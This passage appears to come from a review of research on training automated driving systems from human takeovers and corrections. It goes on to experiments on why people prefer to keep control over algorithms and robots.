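The full method passed 479 scenes, direct imitation 442 and the deployed model 416. Direct imitation, which copies the recordings as they were, did a good deal better than the deployed model, especially on left turns. It did slightly worse when another car cut in, by about five scenes, and when passing obstacles, by about one.

Both sources of candidates mattered. Success fell to 73.2 per cent without the random variants of the model's plans. It was 75.3 per cent with only the half-second shift, 75.9 per cent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.5 per cent with all five shifts. Most of the gain from shifting came with the two longest shifts, which suggests that many drivers reacted much later than the best moment. But success fell to 78.6 per cent when Ren and colleagues used five random variants of each plan instead of three. They report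 one figure for each setting, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

The restrictions on replacing paths made less difference. Without them, the computer could replace any automated driving with a higher-scoring candidate. It replaced 78 per cent of the paths before takeovers, and the success rate was 79.4 per cent, about two points lower than with the restrictions. The success rate was 76.3 per cent with a scorer trained on paired preferences and 77.2 per cent with one trained only to match recordings.

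These tests used recorded scenes rather than road trials, so the other road users repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the car does. For example, a car behind won't slow down if the tested car brakes early, and a driver who would have made room for it on the road won't do so. The checks that Ren and colleagues describe cover valid output and collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. A car that avoids a collision but misses its turning could pass them, although navigation was the most common reason for taking over. The results are good evidence that training on repaired takeovers helps the policy avoid more collisions than training on raw ones, but they don't show how often drivers would still take over.

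### Filtering out casual takeovers on bus routes

In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove unnecessary takeovers before training. Several of the team work for the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng or a related company, and their data comes from autonomous buses with safety drivers on fixed city routes. The system logs a takeover when 30 consecutive frames of automated driving are followed by 20 of manual driving, so a brief touch of the controls doesn't count.

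Many of the logged takeovers were unrelated to the quality of the driving. Yang and colleagues therefore replayed each one in a simulator, let the policy drive, and kept only the 756 cases in which it consistently failed. This filter removes casual takeovers, but it can also remove justified ones if the simulator doesn't reproduce the problem or the policy fails only occasionally.

They keep the frames before the takeover because the policy's mistake usually happens there, and because the driving afterwards may include emergency manoeuvres. From each case the computer makes safe variants, for example by moving the bus slightly or removing irrelevant road users. It also makes unsafe ones, for example by inserting a slow vehicle ahead or moving the bus onto a collision course. The network converts each scene into a list of numbers $z$, and training makes the original's list similar to that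 of a safe variant ($z^+$) and different from that of an unsafe one ($z^-$):

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}+e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z^-)/\tau}} .$$

With $\tau=0.1$, similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.13, and swapping them raises it to 2.13. The policy also copies the human's corrections in the original scenes and the safe variants, and another term keeps it close to the previous version.

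In simulated tests based on more than 2,500 past takeovers, the overall driving score was 44.6 for the original policy, 51.5 after direct imitation of the corrections and 69.7 with DTCCL. Adding the safe variants to direct imitation did not help (51.2), so the gain came from contrasting safe scenes with unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues put the improvement at 48.6 per cent, but by their scores it is 56 per cent over the original policy and 35 per cent over direct imitation. The share of drives without a collision rose only from 94.6 to 96.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from keeping a safer distance in time from other road users and making more progress along the route.

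### Takeovers by a program

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describe related methods that learned from takeovers that involved no human. In both, the expert is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the exact position of everything in the CARLA simulator.

In TakeAD, the program takes over when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the policy's, and drives for two seconds. The policy first learns to copy these corrections, as in DAgger, and then learns from pairs of actions in which the program's action is preferred to the policy's own. After four rounds, the driving score on 220 test routes had risen from 61.8 to 71.4, and the share of routes completed on time without violations had risen from 25 to 41 per cent. A fifth round brought no further improvement.

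After one round, copying alone raised success to 29.8 per cent, preferences alone to 33.2 per cent and both together to 34.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues explain that copying makes good actions more likely but doesn't do enough to suppress bad ones.

*Learning from Mistakes* presents TakeVLA, which, unlike TakeAD, learns from the moments before a takeover. It trains a vision-language-action model, which first writes a short sentence about what to do and why, then plans a path that depends on that sentence. There is no expert driving to copy in the second before a takeover, so for that second TakeVLA trains only the sentence. If the program later took over to prevent a crash, the model learns to write an urgent instruction to stop, which should also change the path.

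Gao and colleagues measured the safety margin as the average time to collision, which is the distance to each road user ahead divided by the speed at which the car is approaching them. Training on the last second before each takeover raised this average from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. The success rate hardly changed (68.0 to 68.4 per cent), so the car mostly kept a larger margin on routes it could already complete.

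In the final stage, the model tries out different sentences in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers. It loses some reward for straying from the program's path and much more for a collision. After three rounds of the full training, the driving score rose from 84.8 to 89.7 and the success rate from 65 to 74 per cent. Results were best when takeovers made up a fifth of the training samples and worst when they made up all of them, since the model then had no ordinary driving to maintain its earlier skills.

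| Source | Who took over | Where the takeovers happened | Where the new policy drove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers | Public roads | Reconstructed scenes with replayed traffic |
| Yang and colleagues, DTCCL | Safety drivers | Public bus routes | Simulator |
| Liu and colleagues, TakeAD | Program | Simulator | Simulator |
| Gao and colleagues, TakeVLA | Program | Simulator | Simulator |

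Unlike a human driver, PDM-Lite does not get distracted or nervous, and it needs no time to reach for the wheel. TakeAD and TakeVLA show that a policy can learn a lot from good takeovers, but neither was tested on the late and unnecessary takeovers that people make. Liu and colleagues say that academic researchers have hardly studied real takeovers because no public data is available.

### What carmakers disclose

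Some of these papers give inside accounts of how companies use takeovers. Yang and colleagues write that the buses upload sensor recordings, the vehicle's motion and the driver's corrections once enough cases have accumulated. A server then trains a new policy, tests it, and sends it back to the buses if it passes. Ren and colleagues describe production cars supplying data in a similar way. They don't name the maker, although one of the two corresponding authors has an address at Changan, another Chinese carmaker. Changan employees also worked on TakeAD, and researchers at Xiaomi's electric-car division worked on TakeVLA, but both papers used only simulated takeovers.

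Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues say how many vehicles supplied the data, over what period, whether the drivers had agreed to the recording, or what share of takeovers was unnecessary. Yang and colleagues give the number of cases they kept after the replay test but not the number they discarded, which would have been a rare measurement of how often safety drivers take over unnecessarily.

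The largest gap in the evidence is whether retraining on takeovers means drivers have to step in less. Ren and colleagues write that carmakers could send such updates to cars over the air, but don't report that any car has received one. Yang and colleagues describe a continuous cycle of driving, retraining and redeployment, but all their reported scores come from a simulator. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether an update helped without takeover rates from the same roads before and after it.

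## Corrections that express a driver's taste

Yang and colleagues kept a bus takeover for training only if their policy failed when it drove the same scene in a simulator. This filter makes sense for a policy shared by a whole fleet, but it discards takeovers in which the car drove safely and the driver wanted something else. In a privately owned car, those takeovers may be worth learning from. In Schwager and colleagues' 2024 commuting study, more than half of all interventions were voluntary ones of this kind.

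Engineers should train differently on corrections that fix mistakes and corrections that express taste. If a car is about to hit a kerb, almost any competent driver would steer away, so one person's correction can improve the policy for everyone. If a driver speeds up in a gentle bend, the car's original speed was acceptable too, and another driver may prefer it, so the engineer should change only the first driver's car, and perhaps only in that bend.

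### Why the same pedal press can be either

A driver who brakes before a turn may be giving way to another car or may just prefer to take turns slowly. The recorded speed and pedal pressure can look the same in both cases. To test how often a computer can tell such cases apart, Schwager trained a classifier on the commuters' interventions and the reasons they gave for them. The classifier chose among 29 reasons using signals such as the car's speed, the pedal positions and the distance to the next turn.

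When drivers sped up on a straight road because they wanted to go faster, the classifier correctly identified this as a preference 98 per cent of the time. When they braked because they wanted to take a turn more slowly, it was correct only 51 per cent of the time, and in 34 per cent of cases it misclassified the preference as a reaction to traffic. The data included the distance to a car directly ahead but nothing about crossing traffic, which a driver at a junction can see.

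The pedal signals added little to the classifier's performance. When Schwager replaced the accelerator signal with random noise, the score fell by 1.4 percentage points. Doing the same to the distance to the next roundabout lowered it by 25.7 points. Schwager suggests that other signals, such as the car's speed, already carry much of the pedal information.

Repetition is another clue, since a driver who speeds up at the same place every day probably does so deliberately. Schwager found that, with no slower car in front, the commuters sped up on 66 per cent of passes through roundabouts, but on only 16 to 34 per cent of passes through other kinds of place, such as curves and straight roads. Individual drivers were not very consistent either. Four of the 17 sped up on at least 90 per cent of their passes through roundabouts, and none did so at any other kind of place. One driver sped up in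 81 per cent of turns and slowed down in 13 per cent.

Changing the car's general behaviour would therefore suit few of these drivers. Schwager proposes changing the speed only at places where a particular driver keeps intervening, such as a speed limit sign where someone has pressed the accelerator all four times they passed it. However, the commuters passed most places only one to five times, so there was little evidence for any one place.

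### A speed controller that remembers

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues built a speed controller that works this way (*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, 2026). It starts as a copy of Porsche's level 1 function, which uses the map to plan a speed, never above the legal limit, for every point on the route. The original doesn't learn from interventions, so a driver who dislikes its speed in a certain bend has to correct it on every trip. The adaptive version updates its planned speeds after each drive.

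It doesn't simply replay what the driver did, because people tend to intervene late and then overreact. Instead, it processes each pedal intervention in three steps. Let the intervention consist of recorded positions $d_0,\dots,d_n$ along the road and the car's speeds $v_0,\dots,v_n$ at those positions. The first step stretches the intervention backwards, so that it begins earlier but ends at the same place:

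$$d_i'=d_i-\alpha\,(d_n-d_i).$$

The stretch factor $\alpha$ is 0.5 (unrelated to the $\alpha$ that divides control between human and policy). The start moves back by at most the distance the car covers in three seconds, so at a steady speed this cap affects only interventions longer than six seconds. The algorithm also stretches less near sharp bends, for safety.

The second step removes the jump in speed that stretching would create at the new starting point. If $v_{\text{driver}}(d)$ is the speed at which the car originally passed position $d$, the gap is $\Delta v=v_{\text{driver}}(d_0')-v_0$. The algorithm adds all of this gap at the start and gradually less towards the end:

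$$v_i'=v_i+\Delta v\left(1-\frac{d_i'-d_0'}{d_n'-d_0'}\right).$$

The third step allows for overreaction by averaging the processed speed $v_{\text{prepro}}$ with the speed $v_{\text{base}}$ that the function had planned:

$$v_{\text{mean}}(d)=\frac{v_{\text{base}}(d)+v_{\text{prepro}}(d)}{2}.$$

A filter then smooths the result, which becomes the planned speed for the next drive.

Suppose the car is slowing down for a lower speed limit, and the driver finds this too early and presses the accelerator from 100 to 140 metres along the road. With $\alpha=0.5$, the start moves to $100-0.5\times(140-100)=80$ metres. If the car was doing 86 km/h at 80 metres and 80 km/h at 100 metres, then $\Delta v$ is 6 km/h. For three points of the intervention, the calculation before smoothing gives:

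| Point | Recorded | New position | Speed after step 2 | Originally planned there | New planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 km/h at 100 m | 80 m | 86 km/h | 86 km/h | 86 km/h |
| Middle | 84 km/h at 120 m | 110 m | 87 km/h | 77 km/h | 82 km/h |
| End | 82 km/h at 140 m | 140 m | 82 km/h | 66 km/h | 74 km/h |

On the next drive the car still slows down, but more gently. If that isn't enough, the driver can press the accelerator again. If the driver demonstrates the same speed every time, the remaining difference between the car's speed and the demonstrated speed halves with each drive.

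The algorithm treats the speed lever differently, copying changes without averaging them. If the driver makes a change shortly after a new speed limit begins, the algorithm applies it to the whole stretch with that limit. The car can therefore learn to drive above the limit.

### What 43 drivers thought of it

Schwager and colleagues tested the controller in a simulator with a moving platform. The 43 participants, all regular users of driver assistance, drove a winding 4.5-kilometre country road, which took about three and a half minutes. After two practice drives, they drove twice with the original function, intervening as they liked, and a third time without intervening. They then did the same with the adaptive version, which had already learned from their second drive with the original. They filled in questionnaires after each set of three drives.

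| Measure | Original | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Intervention rate, pedals and lever combined | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Intervention rate, pedals | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Intervention rate, lever | 39.76% | 12.42% |

All five differences were statistically significant. Forty participants rated the adaptive version's speed profile higher, and three preferred the original's.

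The intervention rate here is the share of driving time during which an intervention was in effect. A lever change counts for as long as the changed speed applies, but not when the adaptive version reapplies it from an earlier drive. Much of the fall in the lever rate therefore shows only that the car reused a stored speed, though this does save the driver work. The pedal rate, which fell by almost half, is better evidence that the algorithm can infer what drivers want, because for pedal interventions it had to estimate the speed they would have preferred.

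All participants drove the original version first, because the adaptive version needed their corrections to learn from. They therefore knew the road and the simulator better when they drove the adaptive version, which may have raised its ratings. The researchers had also told them that the functions adjust to drivers' preferences in some way, so some may have been disappointed when the original didn't. The participants were recruited internally from various departments, and colleagues may rate a prototype more kindly than customers would.

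The whole session lasted an hour, too short to find out whether drivers would eventually stop intervening. Schwager describes an earlier car-following controller by Guo and Jia that also learned from interventions. Its drivers stopped intervening after two rounds of learning, but only two people tested it.

Participants often described the adaptive version's driving as more natural and human-like, but six of them gave it a lower general rating than the original. Several said this was mainly because it gave no explanation for its behavior, although they preferred its speed profile. The display could show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something it had learned earlier. Drivers would have liked an icon or a short text explaining why, since a learned preference can otherwise look like a fault.

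The controller also learned from accidental presses, and the drivers affected found it difficult and irritating to undo the effects. The averaging step may be part of the reason, because each time a driver demonstrates the right speed, it removes only half of the error. Schwager and colleagues suggest classifying each intervention first and learning only from those that a driver repeats at the same place. They could leave this out of the experiment because the simulated road contained no situations outside the function's scope, but on a real road the car would have to distinguish corrections that express a driver's taste from those that respond to traffic.

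### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

In most earlier work on personalised speed control, engineers record how someone drives and train the car to imitate it, without using corrections. They assume that people want to be driven the way they drive.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with 15 students in a simulator. In the first session the students drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session they sat as passengers while the car drove parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. They didn't know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise their own drive.

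The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, measured by features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. But on each of the four driving tasks, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own style. One student said their own recorded driving left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

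The experiment had 15 students and four driving styles, so it can't show how defensive a car people want. The preference for more defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. On the first task, where a slowing car forced a lane change, the students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The simulator also had no moving platform, so the students couldn't feel the braking or the turns.

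Other studies had different results, and Schwager reviews several of them. Griesche and colleagues used a similar two-session design to study motorway overtaking and found that participants generally liked a style close to their own. Ma and Zhang found that people trusted a car more, and took over from it less, when its style matched the one they reported in a questionnaire. In a real car on German motorways, Vasile and colleagues found that defensive drivers were more comfortable with a defensive system than aggressive drivers, who were not comfortable with it. Yusof and colleagues, also using a real car, found that both aggressive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive style, though not a very defensive one.

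The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Griesche and colleagues also saw a slight tendency towards more defensive driving, and all their participants disliked very aggressive styles. De Gelder and colleagues, who let people try different settings from the driver's seat of a real car, found that most wanted the car to close a gap much as they would, but slightly more cautiously. Some of the remaining differences may come from where people sat, since Vasile's participants were in the passenger seat and Yusof's were in the back. The situation also matters. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), which studied the car's position in the lane, some participants preferred their own style, but most preferred a passive one that adapted to traffic.

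Recordings of someone's own driving are therefore doubtful evidence of how that person wants to be driven. Corrections made while the automation is driving are better evidence, because the person is reacting to being driven. Counting these corrections can miss what people want, because it also matters whether they accelerate or brake. In a simulator study of junctions by Lee and colleagues, also in Schwager's review, the car's style made no difference to how often people intervened, but they pressed the accelerator more when the car drove conservatively and the brake more when it drove aggressively.

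*Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026) combines data from manual driving and from overrides. It studies overtaking with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a safe distance from the car ahead. One driver made three round trips on a French motorway: one with the system on and no overriding allowed, one with the system off, and one with the system on and free use of the accelerator. The training data is 140 overtaking manoeuvres, 88 driven manually and 52 in which the driver overrode the system.

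A computer extracted three typical acceleration curves (strong, moderate and almost flat) from these. A classifier then learned to predict which curve the driver would want from the situation just before overtaking, and was right 89 per cent of the time. Nearly all the overrides (49 of 52) had strong or moderate curves, but most of the manual manoeuvres had almost flat ones. The most useful predictors were the car's speed and how far it was below its target speed. Measures of driving style, such as how much the driver's steering varied, hardly helped.

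This suggests that some of what looks like a person's style depends on the situation, though the data comes from a single driver. Xu and colleagues also left out the manoeuvres in which the driver could have overridden the system but didn't, so their model has no examples of driving that this person found good enough. The model has not yet driven a car, but they have begun a closed-loop study in a simulator.

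### Letting the driver explain

If a pedal press or a turn of the wheel is ambiguous, the driver could say what it was for. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a steering correction with spoken words. Its simulated car chooses the path with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to traffic cones and puddles and the position in the lane. The weights represent the driver's preferences, and the car has to learn them.

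Steering alone can teach the wrong weights. If a driver steers away from a cone and through a puddle, the car may conclude that the driver likes puddles. In QuickLAP, one call to a language model picks out the features that the driver's words refer to. A second call estimates how much each weight should change and how clearly the words express this. The new weight for feature $i$ is

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}}=\theta_i+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}.$$

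Here $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the steering correction changed the feature, and $\mu_i$ is the change in weight implied by the words. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is large when the words are vague. $\Lambda_i$ is large for features unrelated to the words, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

Suppose the correction changes the cone and puddle features by 1 each, and the driver says "Stay far from the cones!" If $\Lambda=1$, $\sigma^2=0.1$ and $\mu=2$ for the cones, their weight rises by 1.91, nearly all of it because of the words. If $\Lambda=100$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\mu=0$ for the puddle, its weight rises by only 0.01. If the driver had just said "Be careful", $\sigma^2$ might be 10 and $\mu$ 0.5 for the cones, and their weight would rise by 0.95, mostly because of the steering.

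In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with steering alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. It was 0.30 with a version that used the words only to select the features and the steering for everything else. A version that updated the weights from the words alone did about as well as full QuickLAP in simulation and in a pilot study in which 12 experts corrected a robot arm. Both of these versions gave the language model information about what the physical correction had changed.

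Fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel while speaking, using each method in turn. QuickLAP learned the weights more accurately than steering alone ($p=0.040$) or words alone ($p=0.015$), and participants ranked it above both. They found it more understandable than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Many used phrases that didn't match the features, such as "move to the right lane". One participant said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle, and QuickLAP avoided learning the wrong lesson because it also took the words into account.

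The researchers showed participants how the car should drive and asked them to teach it to drive that way, so the study measured how well people can convey a preference they were given. It didn't test whether the car could learn their own preferences. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each remark took roughly three to six seconds, so spoken corrections can improve the car's later driving but can't help in an emergency.

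The car can also ask drivers what they prefer. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) describe a simulated car that sometimes offers two actions, such as slowing down behind another car or changing lanes to overtake it. It asks only when the answer is likely to improve its driving by more than a set amount. In an online study, 22 people stated their preferred lane and speed, then answered the car's questions. Among those who cared more about speed, the car's average speed was within 8 per cent of their preference, compared with 11 per cent when the car asked at random and 15 per cent when it asked whenever it was uncertain. Myers and colleagues assume that drivers answer immediately, which they say may be unrealistic in city traffic.

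Drivers can also give general instructions. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), people teach a car in a racing game with instructions and demonstrations. A language model turns the instructions into a small program. For "slow down before turns", the program might calculate a desired speed from the sharpness of the next corner, then accelerate or brake in proportion to the gap between the current and desired speeds. Behaviour cloning on the demonstrations then sets the numbers in the program, such as how strongly to brake.

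In the experiment, 17 people taught the car this way, and another 17 used demonstrations alone to train an ordinary neural network. Most of the 34 had little or no experience developing AI. Both groups could teach until they were satisfied. Their cars ended up about equally fast on the training track, but the group that gave instructions needed 44 per cent less demonstration data. That group's cars were also faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers added random errors to the controls. The two groups found their systems equally easy to use.

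InterPReT also shows users what the car has learned, something drivers missed in the Porsche simulator. After each new instruction, the screen displays a summary of the car's strategy in plain English. Some participants used terms from the summary in their next instruction. One read that the car slowed down when a value called "border" indicated a sharp corner, and told it to accelerate fully whenever that value was below 0.4.

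As in the QuickLAP study, participants had a set goal, since they earned a bonus if their car was fast. The method also takes all its numbers from the demonstrations. If someone says "go fast" and then drives slowly, the car treats that slow speed as fast, and it can't follow an instruction to go faster than the demonstration. A person who wants to be driven more gently than they drive would have the same problem.

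## What it means to prefer control to performance

A car that learns from its owner's corrections might eventually drive just as the owner likes, but the owner might still want to be able to override it. One possible reason is that people value control for its own sake. A study has to rule out more ordinary reasons before it can support that one.

### Two cars

Suppose car A drives better than car B on every measure, including safety, comfort and journey time, but has no wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can override it. Car B drives a little worse, but the person in the driver's seat can take over at any moment. Someone who chooses B may have any of six reasons, and changing one detail of the choice would remove each of the first five:

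| Reason for choosing B | Change that removes it |
|---|---|
| They expect their corrections to make B drive better than A | B's figures already include its owners' corrections, and A still does better |
| They want a car that drives in their own style | A drives in any style they ask for |
| They doubt A's figures | They ride in both cars for a year and see independent accident records |
| They enjoy driving | B has buttons for choosing manoeuvres instead of a wheel and pedals |
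| They feel responsible for what the car does | The maker takes full responsibility for both cars |
| They value control itself | None, as long as B can do something they decide and A can't |

If one change makes the person switch to A, it has removed a reason they needed for choosing B. But a person with two reasons, each strong enough alone, will stay with B if only one is removed, so an experimenter also has to combine the changes. Responsibility is probably the hardest reason to remove. A parent may feel responsible for a child in the back seat whatever the manufacturer has promised.

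Someone who still chooses B after all five changes has a preference for control: they value the power to decide how the car drives for its own sake, apart from any better driving it brings. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ stand for everything else the person expects to get from each car, and let $c$ be the value they place on being able to decide. They choose B if

$$V_B + c > V_A .$$

A preference for control means that $c$ is above zero, but a person chooses control over performance only if $c$ is larger than the gap between the cars. Someone with a positive $c$ smaller than that gap will choose A and may still miss having a wheel. The most a person would give up to keep control is their control premium, which economists usually measure in money.

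The claim that people prefer control to performance therefore has four premises, and each needs its own evidence:

1. **People choose the option that performs worse.** This requires a choice with real consequences and a measurement of both options that includes the effect of people's own corrections.
2. **They know that it performs worse.** Researchers need people's own estimates of both options, preferably from before the choice.
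3. **They are not buying a better fit to their taste.** Both cars must drive in the same style, or the outcome must be something that everyone ranks alike, such as money.
4. **They still choose it after experience.** People must use both options, see the results and choose again.

All four could hold for someone who simply enjoys driving or feels responsible, so a study of cars would have to account for those reasons separately. Experiments on betting and delegation avoid some of these difficulties, because the outcome is money and researchers can ask people what they expect to earn.

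### Paying to keep control

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, had people, mostly students, bet on quiz questions. Each person first estimated their chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, and an anonymous partner's chance on ten others. They then chose ten times between two bets. One paid $20 if they later answered one question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed the two estimates they had made, so anyone who cared only about money could pick the bet with the higher estimate.

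By their own estimates, people should have bet on themselves 56.3 per cent of the time, but they did so 59.9 per cent of the time. With accurate estimates the figure would have been 50 per cent, so about two thirds of the excess came from overconfidence and one third from a preference for control. The preference mattered most when the two estimates were close. When they were within ten percentage points of each other, people bet on themselves in 65.8 per cent of choices, compared with a predicted 53.8 per cent. When the gap was more than 20 points, people almost always took the better bet.

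The average person was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control, but the most common premium was zero. Of the 83 people who had a chance to keep control at a cost, 26 did so at least once. Another group chose without estimating any chances and bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. The published version of *The Control Premium* (2014) compares this figure with a predicted 56.4 per cent. Owens and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to bet against their own estimates while looking at them, which would make the smaller gap, measured among people who gave estimates, an underestimate.

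A bet on a partner depends on what someone believes about the partner. The experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) removed that dependence. One person, the principal, has the right to run a project and can hand it to another, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses one of two versions and pays for a level of effort, which equals the percentage chance of success. Without knowing what the agent has chosen, the principal names the lowest effort by the agent at which they would hand over the project. At that level, the principal should find keeping the project and handing it over equally attractive.

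In one of the ten games, the principal gets 100 points if the project fails, 220 if their own version succeeds and 190 if the agent's does. An effort of 60 gives a 60% chance of success and costs 36 points, so running the project at that level is worth $100+0.6\times120-36=136$ points on average. Delegating to an agent who puts in 40 is also worth 136, because the agent pays for the effort. A principal who cared only about average earnings would therefore ask for 40. A principal who asks for 60 will delegate only if the project is worth 154 points on average, and so values control at up to 18 points.

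A principal might also ask for more because they dislike risk or care what the agent earns. To allow for this, Bartling and colleagues later showed the principals the same two gambles without mentioning the project and asked how much certain money they would accept in place of each. On average, the 69 principals valued the gamble from handing over control 16.7 per cent more than the one from keeping it, although they had treated the two as equal when control was at stake. The difference was positive for 83 per cent of them. It roughly doubled when the experimenters doubled all the payments, so it wasn't just a small fixed sum.

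People also didn't seem to think that their involvement brought luck, since 91 per cent would pay nothing to personally roll the dice that settled the outcome. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment in *The intrinsic value of decision rights* and got very similar results for individuals.

These experiments provide good evidence for the first three premises, at least where money is concerned. They provide little evidence about the fourth, because people saw no results before they had finished choosing. In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), people got some experience first, and could then decide for themselves or leave the decision to an algorithm. Fifty people guessed 120 times which of two shapes would bring the better outcome, and saw the result each time. There was no pattern to find, so they were right half the time.

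Participants then made another 120 choices, and before each one they could hand the decision to a computer adviser whose success rate and fee were shown on the screen. When a correct choice won £10, guessing was worth £5 on average, and a free adviser with an 80 per cent success rate was worth £8. In these trials, participants kept control 47 per cent of the time when handing over would have paid better, but handed over only 5 per cent of the time when keeping control would have paid better. The results were almost the same when a wrong choice lost them £10. Keeping control too often cost them about 70 pence a trial.

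Overconfidence didn't explain this, because the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how accurate people thought they were. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were making poor financial choices. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the choice between the two cars. But people had practised only the guessing and never saw how an adviser's choices turned out, and some may have doubted the success rates on the screen.

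### A little control over an algorithm

A driver who keeps the right to override a car will usually let it do most of the driving. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studied a similar arrangement. People predicted how high school students had ranked, from 1 to 100, on a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own judgement or a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 places on average.

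In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, and 76 per cent chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 places. In the second experiment, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 places, 71 per cent for 5 places and 68 per cent for 2.

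Adjusting a forecast by two places makes little difference when the model is usually wrong by far more. If people had mainly wanted to fix its mistakes, they should have cared more about how much they could change. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more control. A general dislike of machines doesn't explain the result. In a further experiment, letting people make small changes raised the share who would use another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, about the same increase as for an algorithm's forecasts.

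However, these people did not sacrifice performance for control. The option to adjust the model led people to better predictions, because those who rejected it mostly did worse. The third experiment comes closer to showing a sacrifice. People made ten predictions with one method, learned how large their errors were, and chose a method for ten more. About half of those who had been free to change the model as much as they liked chose that method again.

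In the second round, people who chose unlimited changes were wrong by 20.3 places on average, compared with 18.2 for those who left the model alone. They had picked the worse method after trying it, but may have believed that their changes helped. People who chose changes of up to 10 places were wrong by 17.9, so keeping some control did not make them less accurate.

### Feeling in control of a robot

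Sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who causes what happens. It differs from a preference for control, since a passenger on a train feels little agency over the driving and may not want any. Researchers measure sense of agency with questionnaires, or indirectly, for example by asking people to judge the time between an action and its effect.

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine using four household robots. Participants answered six questions about matters such as intention, responsibility and predictability, which were used to score their sense of agency with each robot from 1 to 5. The scores, estimated with a statistical model, were 3.4 for a robot the user steers remotely, 2.5 for one the user teaches by demonstration, 1.5 for a fully autonomous one and 1.4 for one steered by a hired stranger.

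The robot that learned from its user thus preserved much of the feeling of control, although it acted by itself. Participants also knew from its description that they could take over if they were unsatisfied, so teaching the robot may not be the only reason they felt in control.

Participants' choice of robot depended on the task. For watering plants or fetching the mail, they preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, most wanted to steer the robot themselves. One explained, "I only trust myself here", which expresses doubt about the robot's performance more than a preference for control. Nobody used a robot or learned how well each one worked, so the study can't test any of the four premises.

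In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010) had ten people with spinal cord injuries pick up objects with a robot arm in three weekly sessions. One group directed every movement of the gripper. The other clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm fetched it. The automatic mode was faster and took fewer commands, but satisfaction averaged 2.00 with it and 2.19 with manual control, on a scale from −3 to 3. A later journal article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), reports that completion times in the two modes were comparable at the end of the study and that the automatic mode took much less effort.

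With so few people, a difference of 0.19 could easily be chance, especially as scores in the automatic group varied widely. The safer conclusion is that saving people effort did not make them noticeably more satisfied. People who needed more clicks tended to be less satisfied, strongly so in the automatic group (correlation −0.90) but only weakly in the manual group (−0.30). People may forgive their own inefficiency more readily than a machine's. Each person tried only one mode, so nobody had to choose between control and performance.

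### Distrust and mistaken beliefs

A sceptic could say that people who refuse to hand over control mostly misjudge who would do better. There is good evidence that such beliefs affect the choice. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were much more likely to hand a decision to an AI system if they expected it to be right. They also revised their expectations only about half as much as the evidence justified. If a car improved enough to justify raising their estimate of its reliability from 60 to 80 per cent, such people would raise it only to 70. They might then reject car A because of how an earlier version drove.

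People can also act sensibly on beliefs that are wrong. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose which of two AI agents would make decisions for them, and 82 per cent chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But where the agents differed in accuracy, only 56 per cent chose the better one, which was not significantly more than chance. Participants gave up the decision whichever agent they chose, so the experiment shows how badly people can judge performance, but not whether they also value control.

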